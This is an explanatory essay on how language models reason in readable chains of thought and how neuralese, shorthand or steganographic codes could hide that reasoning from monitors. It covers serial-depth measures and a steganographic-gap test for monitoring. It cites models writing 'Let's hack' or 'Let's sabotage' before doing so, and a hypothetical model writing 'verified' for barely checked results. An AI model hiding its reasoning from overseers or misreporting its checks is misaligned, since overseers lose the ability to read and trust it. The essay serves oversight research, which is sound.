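# Neuralese and Steganographic Codes in AI Reasoning: What They Can Carry and What They Cost to Maintain and Share

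## How a language model reasons in text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and since late 2024 the strongest models have first produced working, often thousands of words of it, which researchers call the chain of thought. People and other programs can read most of this working, which makes it useful for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their working before doing so.

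Instead of writing out its reasoning in plain language, a model could carry it in internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no words attached (neuralese), in a shorthand of its own, or in a message hidden inside ordinary-looking text (steganography). Such codes might hold more than plain language does, but a reader without the key gets little or nothing from them. The subject reached the general press in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model made it reveal less of its reasoning. To judge the advantages and disadvantages of a private code, one needs to know what the readable text does for the model now.

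### One forward pass

Given the sum 47 + 85 + 69 + 38, a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In many models, a number below a thousand is a single token. The model then uses a table to replace each token with a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through the model's layers, which number in the dozens in a large model. Each layer computes an update for the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The vector at a given position and layer is called the hidden state. It holds what the model has computed so far at that position, such as that the token is a number, that it is the second term of a sum, or perhaps a partial total.

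After the last layer, the program converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "47 + 85 =", the token "132" might get 98 percent, with "122" and thousands of others sharing the rest. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred passes.

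### Attention and the KV cache

Attention lets each position in a layer draw on earlier positions. From every hidden state, the layer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content behind the label. It also computes a query for the current position, compares it with all the earlier keys, and gives the position a blend of the values, weighted toward the best matches. Earlier keys and values never change when new tokens arrive, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

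Later passes can therefore use hidden results that never appeared in the text, as well as the written words. For example, when the model produces its hundredth token, it can look up hidden results from all ninety-nine earlier positions.

The lookup works layer by layer, which limits what each position can use. Layer 20 at the current position reads what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached layer 20. If an earlier position produced a useful result only in layer 30, the current position cannot use it until layer 31. Hidden information can therefore move to later positions and later layers, but never back to earlier layers. According to Korbak and colleagues, a result from the late layers can get back to the early ones only through the written token. A token drawn at the end of one pass enters at the first layer of the next, so all the layers can work on it again.

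### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must follow one another before something is written down as text. Adding the example sum from left to right takes three steps: 47 + 85 = 132, 132 + 69 = 201, and 201 + 38 = 239. But two people could do it in two rounds. In the first, one adds 47 and 85 while the other adds 69 and 38, and in the second, they add 132 and 107. Layers are good at this kind of parallel work, but they cannot extend a chain in which each step needs the previous result past the last layer.

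Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the idea exact with a measure from complexity theory. They break a model's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. They then mark the points where the model produces something readable and count the operations on the longest path between two such points. An exact value would require finding the shallowest equivalent network, which is generally intractable, so they give upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest version they analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

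A rule of thumb for a standard model comes from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, who use slightly different counting rules:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden-state vector and S the number of tokens in the text, with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none deeper than 17,000 and little growth in depth over recent years. Developers have improved reasoning mostly by having models write more tokens.

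On this measure, a long chain of thought adds no hidden depth. Each forward pass ends in a readable token, so the longest unreadable stretch is still one forward pass, however much the model writes.

The measure has already come up in a public dispute. According to The Information's source, Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers several times before producing a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues find this less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as those models. Raschka, who writes on model design, notes that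 repeating layers adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers do, and does not by itself remove the written reasoning.

### What written notes add

With notes, the model can take the example sum one addition at a time, starting by writing "47 + 85 = 132". The 132 is now an input token, so the next pass can use it from the first layer and needs to do only one more addition. Without notes, the model has to get from the four numbers to "239" in the pass that produces the answer, helped only by any partial results that earlier positions stored at low enough layers.

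Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much written reasoning helps models add a list of numbers. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words, and asked for the total. They recorded the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. When answering directly, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 fell short of that threshold on lists longer than six words. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 met it on lists of more than 100 words, and GPT-5 on lists of up to 2,176.

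This result does not establish that the models ran out of depth. Sinha and colleagues point out that a plain sum can in theory be done in parallel, at a depth that does not grow with the list. They repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which most complexity theorists believe do need growing depth, and the models without notes could not multiply even two matrices. But a single matrix product is also a shallow computation. Gemma 3 27B failed beyond six additions, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues put its upper limit at 11,662 operations in a row. These models had learned to do far less in one pass than their depth allows.

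So hidden reasoning can improve without a change of architecture, and it seems to have done so. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer arithmetic problems of five to seven operations without writing out any steps. GPT-4 got about 10 percent right, Claude Opus 4.5 about 47 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 53 percent. Some of the gain may come from extra layers, since the companies do not publish how many layers these models have. On a set of fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent without written reasoning and 90.6 percent when allowed 12,000 tokens of it.

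Greenblatt also inserted meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. This raised Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 percent. The filler was part of the prompt, so the model could not have stored anything in the choice of words. One explanation, from the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is that the hidden states at the filler positions do some of the computing, and the pass that produces the answer looks up the results through the KV cache. Filler adds room for parallel work but no depth. Real notes add both, and they raised the score by about 45 points, compared with six for filler. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of depth, because a model with 12,000 tokens can also check its work and start over. Filler also doesn't always help: GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from it, and Gemini 3 Pro got much worse at the arithmetic.

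Theoretical results are consistent with this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a standard transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems when it must answer without intermediate steps. If it can write T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a logical circuit with T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that the steps add little to what a model can solve if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add a good deal if it grows in proportion to that length. Both results describe what a model could compute with suitable weights as problems get larger, and neither guarantees that training will find those weights.

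Evidence from inside trained models also suggests that they use the reasoning they write. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes attention heads that attend specifically to the model's own earlier tokens and carry interim results forward. The survey also gives reasons not to treat the text as a full transcript of the model's reasoning. Models can still reach the right answer when their internal computation goes wrong at an early step, and some of the written reasoning justifies an answer after the fact.

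Reasoning in text also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, in tasks such as multiplication and division where models without long reasoning did very poorly. Each token required a forward pass, so anyone paying for the computation has a reason to want a denser code.

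### Rewarding the answer

Models write their notes in human language because of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. Predicting that text requires using "therefore" and "132" roughly as people do, so a newly pre-trained model uses them that way. Korbak and colleagues call this habit a natural-language prior.

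The next stage pulls on the text differently. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the developer sets problems with checkable answers, lets the model attempt them, and adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. The clearest public account is by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. For its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 attempts at each question. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the working stood between the proper markers. Each attempt then got a score relative to its group:

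advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts are correctly formatted, but only four reach the right answer. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the whole text of the right attempts more likely, including any detours and strange words. No part of the reward depends on whether a person could follow the reasoning.

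R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, but its written reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

Two features of this training keep the text close to ordinary language, though neither requires it. The first is a penalty on R1-Zero for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek-AI replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed too. The second is that the model writes in discrete tokens. Training adjusts a network by calculating how a tiny change in each number would affect the result, and there is no tiny change between the token "132" and the token "133". As Sheffield and colleagues stress,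 these calculations therefore stop at each written token. Training can favour some of the texts the model already tends to produce over others, but it cannot adjust the text gradually towards whatever would be most useful in the next pass, as it could if the model used vectors instead of tokens.

People may decide to keep a model's notes to itself in readable human language, despite the drawbacks. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports Pachocki's statement that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, but company policy can change if the drawbacks grow. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* collects the usual arguments on both sides. Text loses much of the information in the hidden state, which is a reason to abandon it. But natural language may be a strong local optimum, meaning that it works well enough, and is hard enough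 to move away from, that models keep using it.

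## What counts as neuralese, shorthand or a hidden code

People have used the word "neuralese" for most of the ways a model could stop reasoning in plain language. According to *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a post that proposes a common vocabulary, researchers have misunderstood each other because some meant endless loops of internal vectors and others meant an alien language written in ordinary tokens. Decoding the reasoning would be a quite different problem in each case.

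### From messages between agents to loops inside one model

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) introduced the word "neuralese" for messages that small neural networks learn to send each other. In one of the paper's games, two cars that can't see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. At each step, a car's network takes in what the car observes, its own memory vector from the previous step and a message from the other car, then produces a score for each possible action, a new memory vector and a new message.

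The message is a list of real numbers, and nobody tells the networks what the numbers should mean. Unlike tokens, these numbers can change gradually during training, towards whatever helps the receiver. The cars might learn to report their exact positions, or only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. An observer cannot easily tell which from the numbers, so Andreas and colleagues looked for English phrases that would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation as the message does.

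Each network in this game sends one vector to its partner and another to itself. Andreas and colleagues cite an earlier observation that such a pair can be treated as a single recurrent network, one that feeds its own output back in at the next step. The present meaning of neuralese is close to this, with one language model sending vectors to itself. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* describes neuralese as passing a model's vectors back to its early layers without having to go through a token. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* defines it as reasoning in vectors to arbitrary depth, which recurrence makes possible. Surveys such as *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025) call the same family of methods latent reasoning.

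*Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden* uses "neuralese" more loosely, listing it beside "latent space" and "deep embeddings" as a name for whatever a network computes between input and output. By that standard, every language model uses neuralese in every forward pass, so the word no longer distinguishes a model that writes out its steps from one that doesn't. The narrower usage is more helpful, but it needs a limit on how much hidden computation counts as ordinary.

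### Roger's test

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, set such a limit. A system reasons mainly in text, on this definition, if it meets two conditions:

- **Text bottlenecks.** No path of more than 100,000 serial operations runs without passing through words or pieces of words that make sense to at least some people. The words need not be a truthful account of the reasoning.
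- **Long thoughts.** The system uses at least a million serial operations to produce its answer.

Only "heavy" operations count, such as multiplying by a matrix. Roger counts two for the attention part of each layer and two for the part that follows it, or about 400 for one pass of GPT-3. If GPT-3 writes 1,000 tokens, it performs about 400,000 operations in a row, too few for long thoughts. With 10,000 tokens it performs about four million, which is enough, and a readable token still appears every 400 operations, so it meets both conditions. An image generator that refines a picture 1,000 times through 100 layers fails the first condition because no words appear along the way. Roger notes that if a neuron needs a millisecond to fire, a human brain can do 100,000 operations in a row in 100 seconds.

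Only failing the first condition suggests neuralese. A model that gives short answers fails the second condition, but it may have no hidden reasoning beyond the usual single pass.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts this definition but lowers the limit to 10,000 operations, because 100,000 is so far beyond what current models do. Its example is Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers. The post counts five heavy operations per layer, one more than Roger does, for a total of 470 per forward pass. The model would have to run through all its layers 22 times without writing anything before it crossed the lower limit, and 213 times before it crossed Roger's. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens on the twenty-second run, but 470 is far enough below 10,000 that small disagreements about counting don't change which side of the limit a forward pass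 falls on.

These figures are not comparable with the serial depths that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. Roger counts multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix as one heavy operation, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it as adding 13 to the depth, one for the multiplications and 12 for summing the results in pairs. Their bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B therefore does not put that model over the 10,000 limit.

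Deciding which tokens are readable is harder. Roger requires that they make sense to somebody. Sheffield and colleagues look at where the tokens came from, so that a company can apply the rule before it trains a model. Under their rule, the model must start from pre-training on human text or similar material. Its developers must not add tokens that have no human meaning or change the model so that it reads its tokens as some other kind of data.

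Under these rules, a model that reasons in newly invented tokens is reasoning opaquely, even though it writes at every step. So is a system that converts its vectors into English paragraphs and back into the same vectors, because the paragraphs, however readable, serve as a storage format for numbers. Sheffield and colleagues still count reasoning in ordinary tokens as text when training has gradually garbled it, however hard it is to read, because nobody can know before training how garbled it will become. The "13 Arguments" post also leaves drift towards alien dialects outside its definition of neuralese. Roger's wording, however, would stop counting such reasoning as text once nobody could understand it.

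### Codes made of text

If the information is in visible tokens, anyone can copy the message, but reading it requires the codebook, which may be a key, a convention or the weights of a particular model. If the text also looks like an innocent message about something else, an overseer may notice nothing odd and so have no reason to look for a codebook.

| Code | Where the information sits | Who holds the codebook | Does the text look innocent? |
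|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralese | In vectors | The model that produced them, and perhaps close relatives | There is no text |
| Cipher | In scrambled symbols | Anyone with the key | No |
| Shorthand | In clipped or invented words | Anyone who has learned the convention, sometimes only the model | Usually not |
| Semantic drift | In ordinary words with changed senses | The model whose usage changed | Often, though nobody may have intended it |
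| Steganographic code | In choices of wording, inside a text about something else | Sender and receiver | Yes |

Suppose a model has to record that a coin shows heads. The cipher Rot13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "heads" becomes "urnqf". In shorthand, the note might be "c=H". With a steganographic code, the model could begin a remark about the weather with a vowel to mean heads. Over months of training, semantic drift might lead the model to write "settled" instead of "heads" without following any such rule.

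*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* classes compressed sentences, mixtures of languages, invented languages and jargon as linguistic drift, and recommends that people stop calling them neuralese or steganography. That seems right, because a reader can at least see that clipped or mixed language is strange and ask what it means.

But strangeness is generally a poor guide to whether text contains a hidden message. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that hidden messages can look entirely normal, while odd text may be a harmless by-product of training. For example, they say it is unclear whether some peculiar wording from OpenAI's o3 model is a hidden message or such a by-product.

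### Comparing two readers

Under the classical statistical definition of steganography, a hidden message is secure if no test can distinguish the text that carries it from ordinary text. Applying this definition requires a sample of ordinary text for comparison. For a model's reasoning, this is circular, because we would need to know which reasoning is free of hidden messages before we could collect the sample.

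Anwar and colleagues propose to look at what people or models can do with a text. They imagine two readers. The Receiver knows the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. Each attempts a task, such as answering a question, with the text and without it:

usable information = best average score with the text − best average score without it

steganographic gap = Receiver's usable information − Sentinel's usable information

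They call the text steganographic if the gap is positive. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's usable information gives the share of that information that the Sentinel cannot use.

The smallest example uses a single coin. A sender sees how it landed and writes "heads" or "tails", and both readers then guess. Without the message, each is right half the time. If the sender writes the truth, both are always right, so each gains 50 percentage points and the gap between their gains is zero.

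Now suppose the sender and the Receiver share a secret key, the result of another fair coin toss. If the key is tails, the sender writes the opposite of the truth. The Receiver knows when to reverse the message, so it is still always right. Without the key, the Sentinel sees a message that is true only half the time, so the message doesn't help it guess. The gap is 50 points, and the private share is 1, the highest possible value.

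In an intermediate case, the sender reverses only one message in four, and the Sentinel knows this. If the Sentinel takes every message at face value, it is right 75 percent of the time, a gain of 25 points. The gap is 25 points, and the private share is one half.

The same calculation works for language models. Anwar and colleagues trained models to follow a series of coin flips using codewords in their reasoning. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A second could write "Sun" or "East" for heads, and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A model trained without codewords could use almost none of the second model's reasoning, and the private share was 0.92. When the model that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" read the same reasoning, the share fell to 0.29.

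That was much lower than the 0.70 for the model trained without codewords when it read "Sun" and "Moon", although the reader lacked two codewords in both cases. Perhaps a model that has already learned one pair can more easily guess the other. The number of codewords a reader lacks is a poor predictor of how private a text will be. A reader can also work out the missing meanings. When the researchers made a Sentinel reason for longer about the "Sun" and "Moon" text, it did so more often, and the gap shrank.

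By this definition, a text can be steganography without looking innocent, because the gap measures how private the text is. "Moon" is an odd thing to write about a coin, and Rot13 looks like nonsense, yet both can produce a large gap. Anwar and colleagues show that the definition recovers the classical idea if the task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message. Suppose half the texts do. The Receiver can always tell, so it gains 50 points over guessing. If the Sentinel's best accuracy is 60 percent, it gains 10 points, and the private share is 40/50, or 0.8. A share of 1 would mean that the messages were perfectly hidden.

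The result depends heavily on the task. Rot13 changes letters but not digits, so a Sentinel could still get the answer to a school mathematics problem from an enciphered solution, and the gap was close to zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode", which the researchers had inserted into some of the solutions.

In practice the best scores are estimates, and they can be wrong. Ordinary text will seem to contain a code if researchers prompt the Sentinel badly, and a real code will seem to be absent if the Receiver deliberately does badly on the task. Using a weaker model as the Sentinel can also distort the result. One such model gained more from plain reasoning than the Receiver did, because it had more to learn, so the gap was negative.

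### Hard cases

**A looped transformer that still writes every token.** Such a model uses recurrent depth, returning its hidden state to the early layers before it writes each token. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* describes neuralese this way. By Roger's test, though, the model is far from neuralese, since one of Qwen3-235B's size that made two passes through its layers would do only 940 heavy operations between tokens.

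The test gives the better answer here. As Sheffield and colleagues observe, two runs through 60 layers are about as deep as one run through 120, and nobody would call an ordinary 120-layer model a neuralese model. With enough repetitions, the looped model gradually becomes one. OpenAI's chief scientist has stated that the company's Astra model is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If so, Astra is far below both limits, unless GPT-4 was many times deeper than any model whose design is public.

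**Meaningless filler.** Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots contain no message, so they aren't a code made of text, and they aren't neuralese in Roger's sense because filler adds no depth. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* classifies this separately, as hidden parallelized reasoning.

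Filler can also distort the comparison of two readers. In Greenblatt's experiments, it helped Claude Opus 4.5 but did almost nothing for GPT-4.1. With Opus as Receiver and GPT-4.1 as Sentinel, a meaningless string of numbers would show a positive gap and count as steganography. These two models are not similar in ability, but even well-matched models may benefit from filler to different degrees. A simple check is to replace the filler with different filler. If the Receiver does just as well, the original filler contained no message.

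**Mathematical notation and expert jargon.** Most people can't read an integral sign, and a patient may struggle with a cardiologist's notes. This kind of notation is dense, but its codebook is in textbooks that a capable model has read. The gap is therefore about zero for a Sentinel of similar ability. It would be large if the Sentinel were a layperson, but it would then mostly measure education. It seems more useful to ask whether a reader can get the codebook without the writer's help. By that standard, established jargon is public, while terms that a model coins for itself are private until somebody works them out.

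A convention can be public even if nobody has written it down. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone if the applicant was English and a positive tone if the applicant was Welsh, without naming the nationality. In the training data, nationality alone determined who got a loan. The model then had to predict the decision from its own summary. The tone was a code of sorts, but any competent reader could already interpret it. An untrained copy of the model predicted the decisions from the same summaries as well as the trained model did, with 88 percent accuracy.

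**A word in a slightly private sense.** A model might come to write "verified" for results it has only glanced at a second time. The sentence looks innocent, nobody planned a code, and most of the text means what it seems to mean. If the task is to give the final answer, both readers will probably do equally well, so the gap will be zero. The gap appears only when somebody asks how well the model tested the result, and an overseer may never think to ask.

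The formal definition also understates the harm in this case. It measures the Sentinel's usable information by the best possible use of a text, which includes ignoring anything misleading, so the result can never fall below zero. A real supervisor who takes "verified" at its usual meaning can end up worse off than one who never saw the notes.

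## How much more a vector can carry than a word

Giving up readable reasoning makes sense only if the replacement is better at something, and the usual candidate is capacity. The argument has four premises:

- A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, and 16.6 bits are enough to pick one item out of 100,000.
- The hidden state behind the token is much larger. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.
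- Each time the model writes a token, it loses the difference.
- Some of what it loses would have helped with later steps.

If all of this holds, a model that passed its vectors on directly should reason better, or in fewer steps. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites a similar calculation from the forecast *AI 2027*. It also paraphrases the writer Eric Drexler, who thought it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors were made up of tokens for "mouth noises".

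The arithmetic is right, but it compares the maximum information a token can carry with the storage a vector takes up. A model may use only a small part of either.

### Raw bits and usable bits

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set out the comparison for a whole chain of reasoning:

information in text ≤ N × log₂ V

information in vectors ≤ T × g × d × B

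N is the number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. T is the number of reasoning steps, g is the number of vectors per step, and d is the number of entries in each vector. B is the number of bits per entry that survive rounding and noise.

B, the number of usable bits per entry, could be anything from 16 down to a small fraction of one. Suppose a vector of 4,096 entries replaces a written step of 20 tokens. The tokens carry at most 332 bits, so the vector has the higher limit as long as B is above 332/4,096, or about 0.08. This could be true even if most of the vector were noise. But a model may not use the extra capacity for anything useful. Chen and colleagues warn that vectors may also hold chance correlations, or content that has drifted away from what the model learned from language.

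Experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, suggest that only a small part of a vector's raw capacity is usable. The researchers trained GPT-2 to replace the written steps in school mathematics problems with vectors. Their best method got 34.9 percent of the problems right with one vector per step and 39.1 percent with two. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 12,288 raw bits in a vector, while an equation of ten tokens carries at most about 160. If the model could have used just 2 percent of the raw bits, one vector per step should have been enough. But the second vector may instead have helped by giving the model another pass through its layers. With one vector for every written token, accuracy approached the 43.1 percent of written reasoning but did not exceed it. The researchers had trained the model to make these vectors imitate written steps, which probably limited how far the vectors could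 improve on them.

Text also carries far less information than its maximum, because grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at any point. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English text letter by letter and estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter. A token of four letters would then carry about four bits.

For a model's own reasoning, the figure can be far lower. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B's uncertainty about each next token averaged about 0.26 bits. At that rate, 1,000 tokens carry 260 bits, which 16 tokens could carry at their maximum. This is only a rough guide, because the model was running under an experimental method that blends tokens instead of choosing one.

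These two estimates differ mainly because Shannon's volunteers saw only the preceding text, whereas a model's last layers have already computed what comes next. Once a model has computed 47 + 85, it writes "132" with near certainty, so the token carries almost no information by the second measure, even though the next pass can use the result.

If a model always picks its most probable token, the question fully determines the notes it writes. Strictly speaking, neither those notes nor any vector the model computes from the question adds information to it. The notes still help because they spare the next step some work. The number of bits a step can pass on limits how many different results it can convey, but does not measure how much work those results save.

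### What the token cuts off

After a model writes a token, later passes can still use information from the rest of its hidden state through the KV cache. In a model with 60 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, if every key and value is as long as the hidden state, each position takes up 60 × 2 × 4,096 × 16 bits, or about 7.9 million bits. That is 120 times the size of one hidden state. Many models let attention heads share keys and values, but even if sharing cuts the total to an eighth, the cache still holds as much per position as 15 hidden states. Each layer reads only a weighted blend of the cached values, but that blend is thousands of numbers long.

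The token cuts off the route from the late layers back to the early ones. A commenter on the "13 Arguments" post points out that hidden thinking can already span the whole reasoning trace but must stay shallow. The bottleneck therefore limits serial depth much more than it limits total bandwidth.

Suppose a model's late layers have rated 40 possible chess moves, and it writes down the best one. The other 39 ratings may still be in the cache, but the next pass can use them only in its own late layers, where few layers remain to process them. To examine three of the moves closely, the model has to write all three down. If it could feed the vector back instead, all 40 ratings would reach the first layer together. So the bottleneck forces the model to write extra tokens, and it needs the most when a step produces many results that all need more work.

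Theory gives little reason to think that narrow steps prevent a model from solving a problem, though they may require it to write more steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses a simplified model of attention that limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. Any problem a computer can solve can be broken into written steps that each need only a constant amount of bandwidth, as long as the model can write enough of them.

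A theorem also sets a limit on what a model can do in one pass, based on its bandwidth, which is the number of attention heads times the numbers per head times the bits per number. For a single-layer model with a bandwidth of 65,536, however, the limit would apply only to prompts of more than 2²⁵⁶ tokens, and with more layers the prompts would have to be even longer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore uses the theorem as a reason to study serial depth, not to predict where models fail.

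The case for vectors is therefore narrower. They would help when a late-layer result contains too much information to write in a few tokens and the next step has to process it deeply. The 4,000-to-one ratio is almost no guide to how often that happens in real reasoning, which has to be measured.

### Several paths in one vector

The best-developed example is a search that keeps several possibilities open. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token's vector. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that this lets a transformer with just two layers search a graph along all branches at once.

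A small graph shows how it works. There are arrows from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and G to F. Starting from A, can one reach E or F? Written reasoning might follow A to B to D, find a dead end, go back, and then try C and E. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each vector is a sum of the vectors for all the points reached so far, scaled to length 1:

start: A

after one step: (A + B + C) / √3

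after two steps: (A + B + C + D + E) / √5

Before each step, the first layer marks every arrow with its start and end points. The second layer attends to all arrows that start at a point already in the sum and adds their end points to it. A final operation removes noise and makes the weights equal. To answer the question, the model compares the last vector with the vectors for E and F. The overlap is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for E and zero for F, so the answer is E.

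In general, this search takes vectors about as many steps as the longest of the shortest paths between two points. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of points. If there are 100 points and that longest path is ten steps, vectors need about ten steps and the text method needs on the order of 10,000. But nobody has proved that text needs so many, and Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work. The vectors also have to be long, because each point in the vocabulary gets its own direction. A vector that can represent any subset of 100 points needs at least 100 entries, while text can list the same subset using one token per point.

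It is less clear whether trained models search this way. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch and found that it attended mainly to arrows it could already reach, as the proof predicts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found signs of parallel search in small models trained from scratch. Removing the vectors from a two-layer model lowered its accuracy from 94.5 percent to 13.8 percent. But when they fine-tuned existing language models to use Coconut, removing the vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Those models had learned to get the answer directly from the question and then carry it along.

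They also tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds back an average of token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of a single token. In QwQ-32B, the result was almost identical to feeding back the most likely token, and the difference mostly disappeared within the first few layers. Ordinary pre-training seems to cause this. When they gave Pythia-1B an equal mixture of several tokens, its last layers settled on one of them, and this tendency grew stronger during pre-training.

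*LaTER* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It reports that uncertainty about the next token tends to rise while Qwen3-14B reasons in vectors, which might mean that the model is searching more broadly or, equally, that the vectors are getting noisier. The paper does not claim that this measure alone explains what happens. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model reasons in superposition only if it holds competing wrong candidates at the same time. Keeping options open also has a drawback. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that high certainty helps a latent reasoner carry out steps precisely but hinders exploration.

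Vectors may have a more important advantage than parallel search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that vectors could be useful because they can express intermediate results that match no word. A vector can record that one plan looks slightly better than another without settling on "probably" or "almost certainly". It can also represent how a surface looks, or a resemblance between two proofs that nobody has named. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), adds that vectors suit images better than words do, and that most tokens in written reasoning serve to keep the text coherent.

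Text can approximate many of these plausible advantages. A model can write "0.73", or describe an unnamed resemblance in a sentence and then name it, though a vector again takes fewer steps.

### What the theorems prove

Several proofs quantify the saving by describing how much extra computation a transformer needs as its input grows, assuming ideal weights and some widely believed conjectures about complexity. The table draws on *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* and a later paper by the same authors. In it, n is the length of the input or, for a graph, the number of points. State tracking means following something through a series of changes, such as five cups through many swaps. Graph connectivity means deciding whether a path leads from one point to another.

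| What the model gets beyond a single pass | What it can then solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Highly parallel problems only |
| Vectors whose length grows as a power of n | Still only those |
| About log n written tokens | Still only those |
| About log n repeats of its layers | State tracking and graph connectivity as well |
| About n written tokens | State tracking as well |
| About n² written tokens | Graph connectivity as well |
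| As many written tokens as any fixed power of n | Every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

The results on repeated layers and longer vectors come from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). In the paper's method for graphs, the model first finds all pairs of points with a path of at most two arrows between them, then combines these into paths of up to four arrows, then eight, doubling the limit each round. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points. But the method also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n points, which is a billion tokens for 1,000 points.

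They also tested state tracking on trained models. Adding about five layers doubled the length of the series a model could follow, whereas doubling the length of its vectors lengthened it by only about seven items. Longer vectors are therefore a poor substitute for depth. If feeding vectors back makes a model better at this kind of problem, the improvement probably comes from the extra passes.

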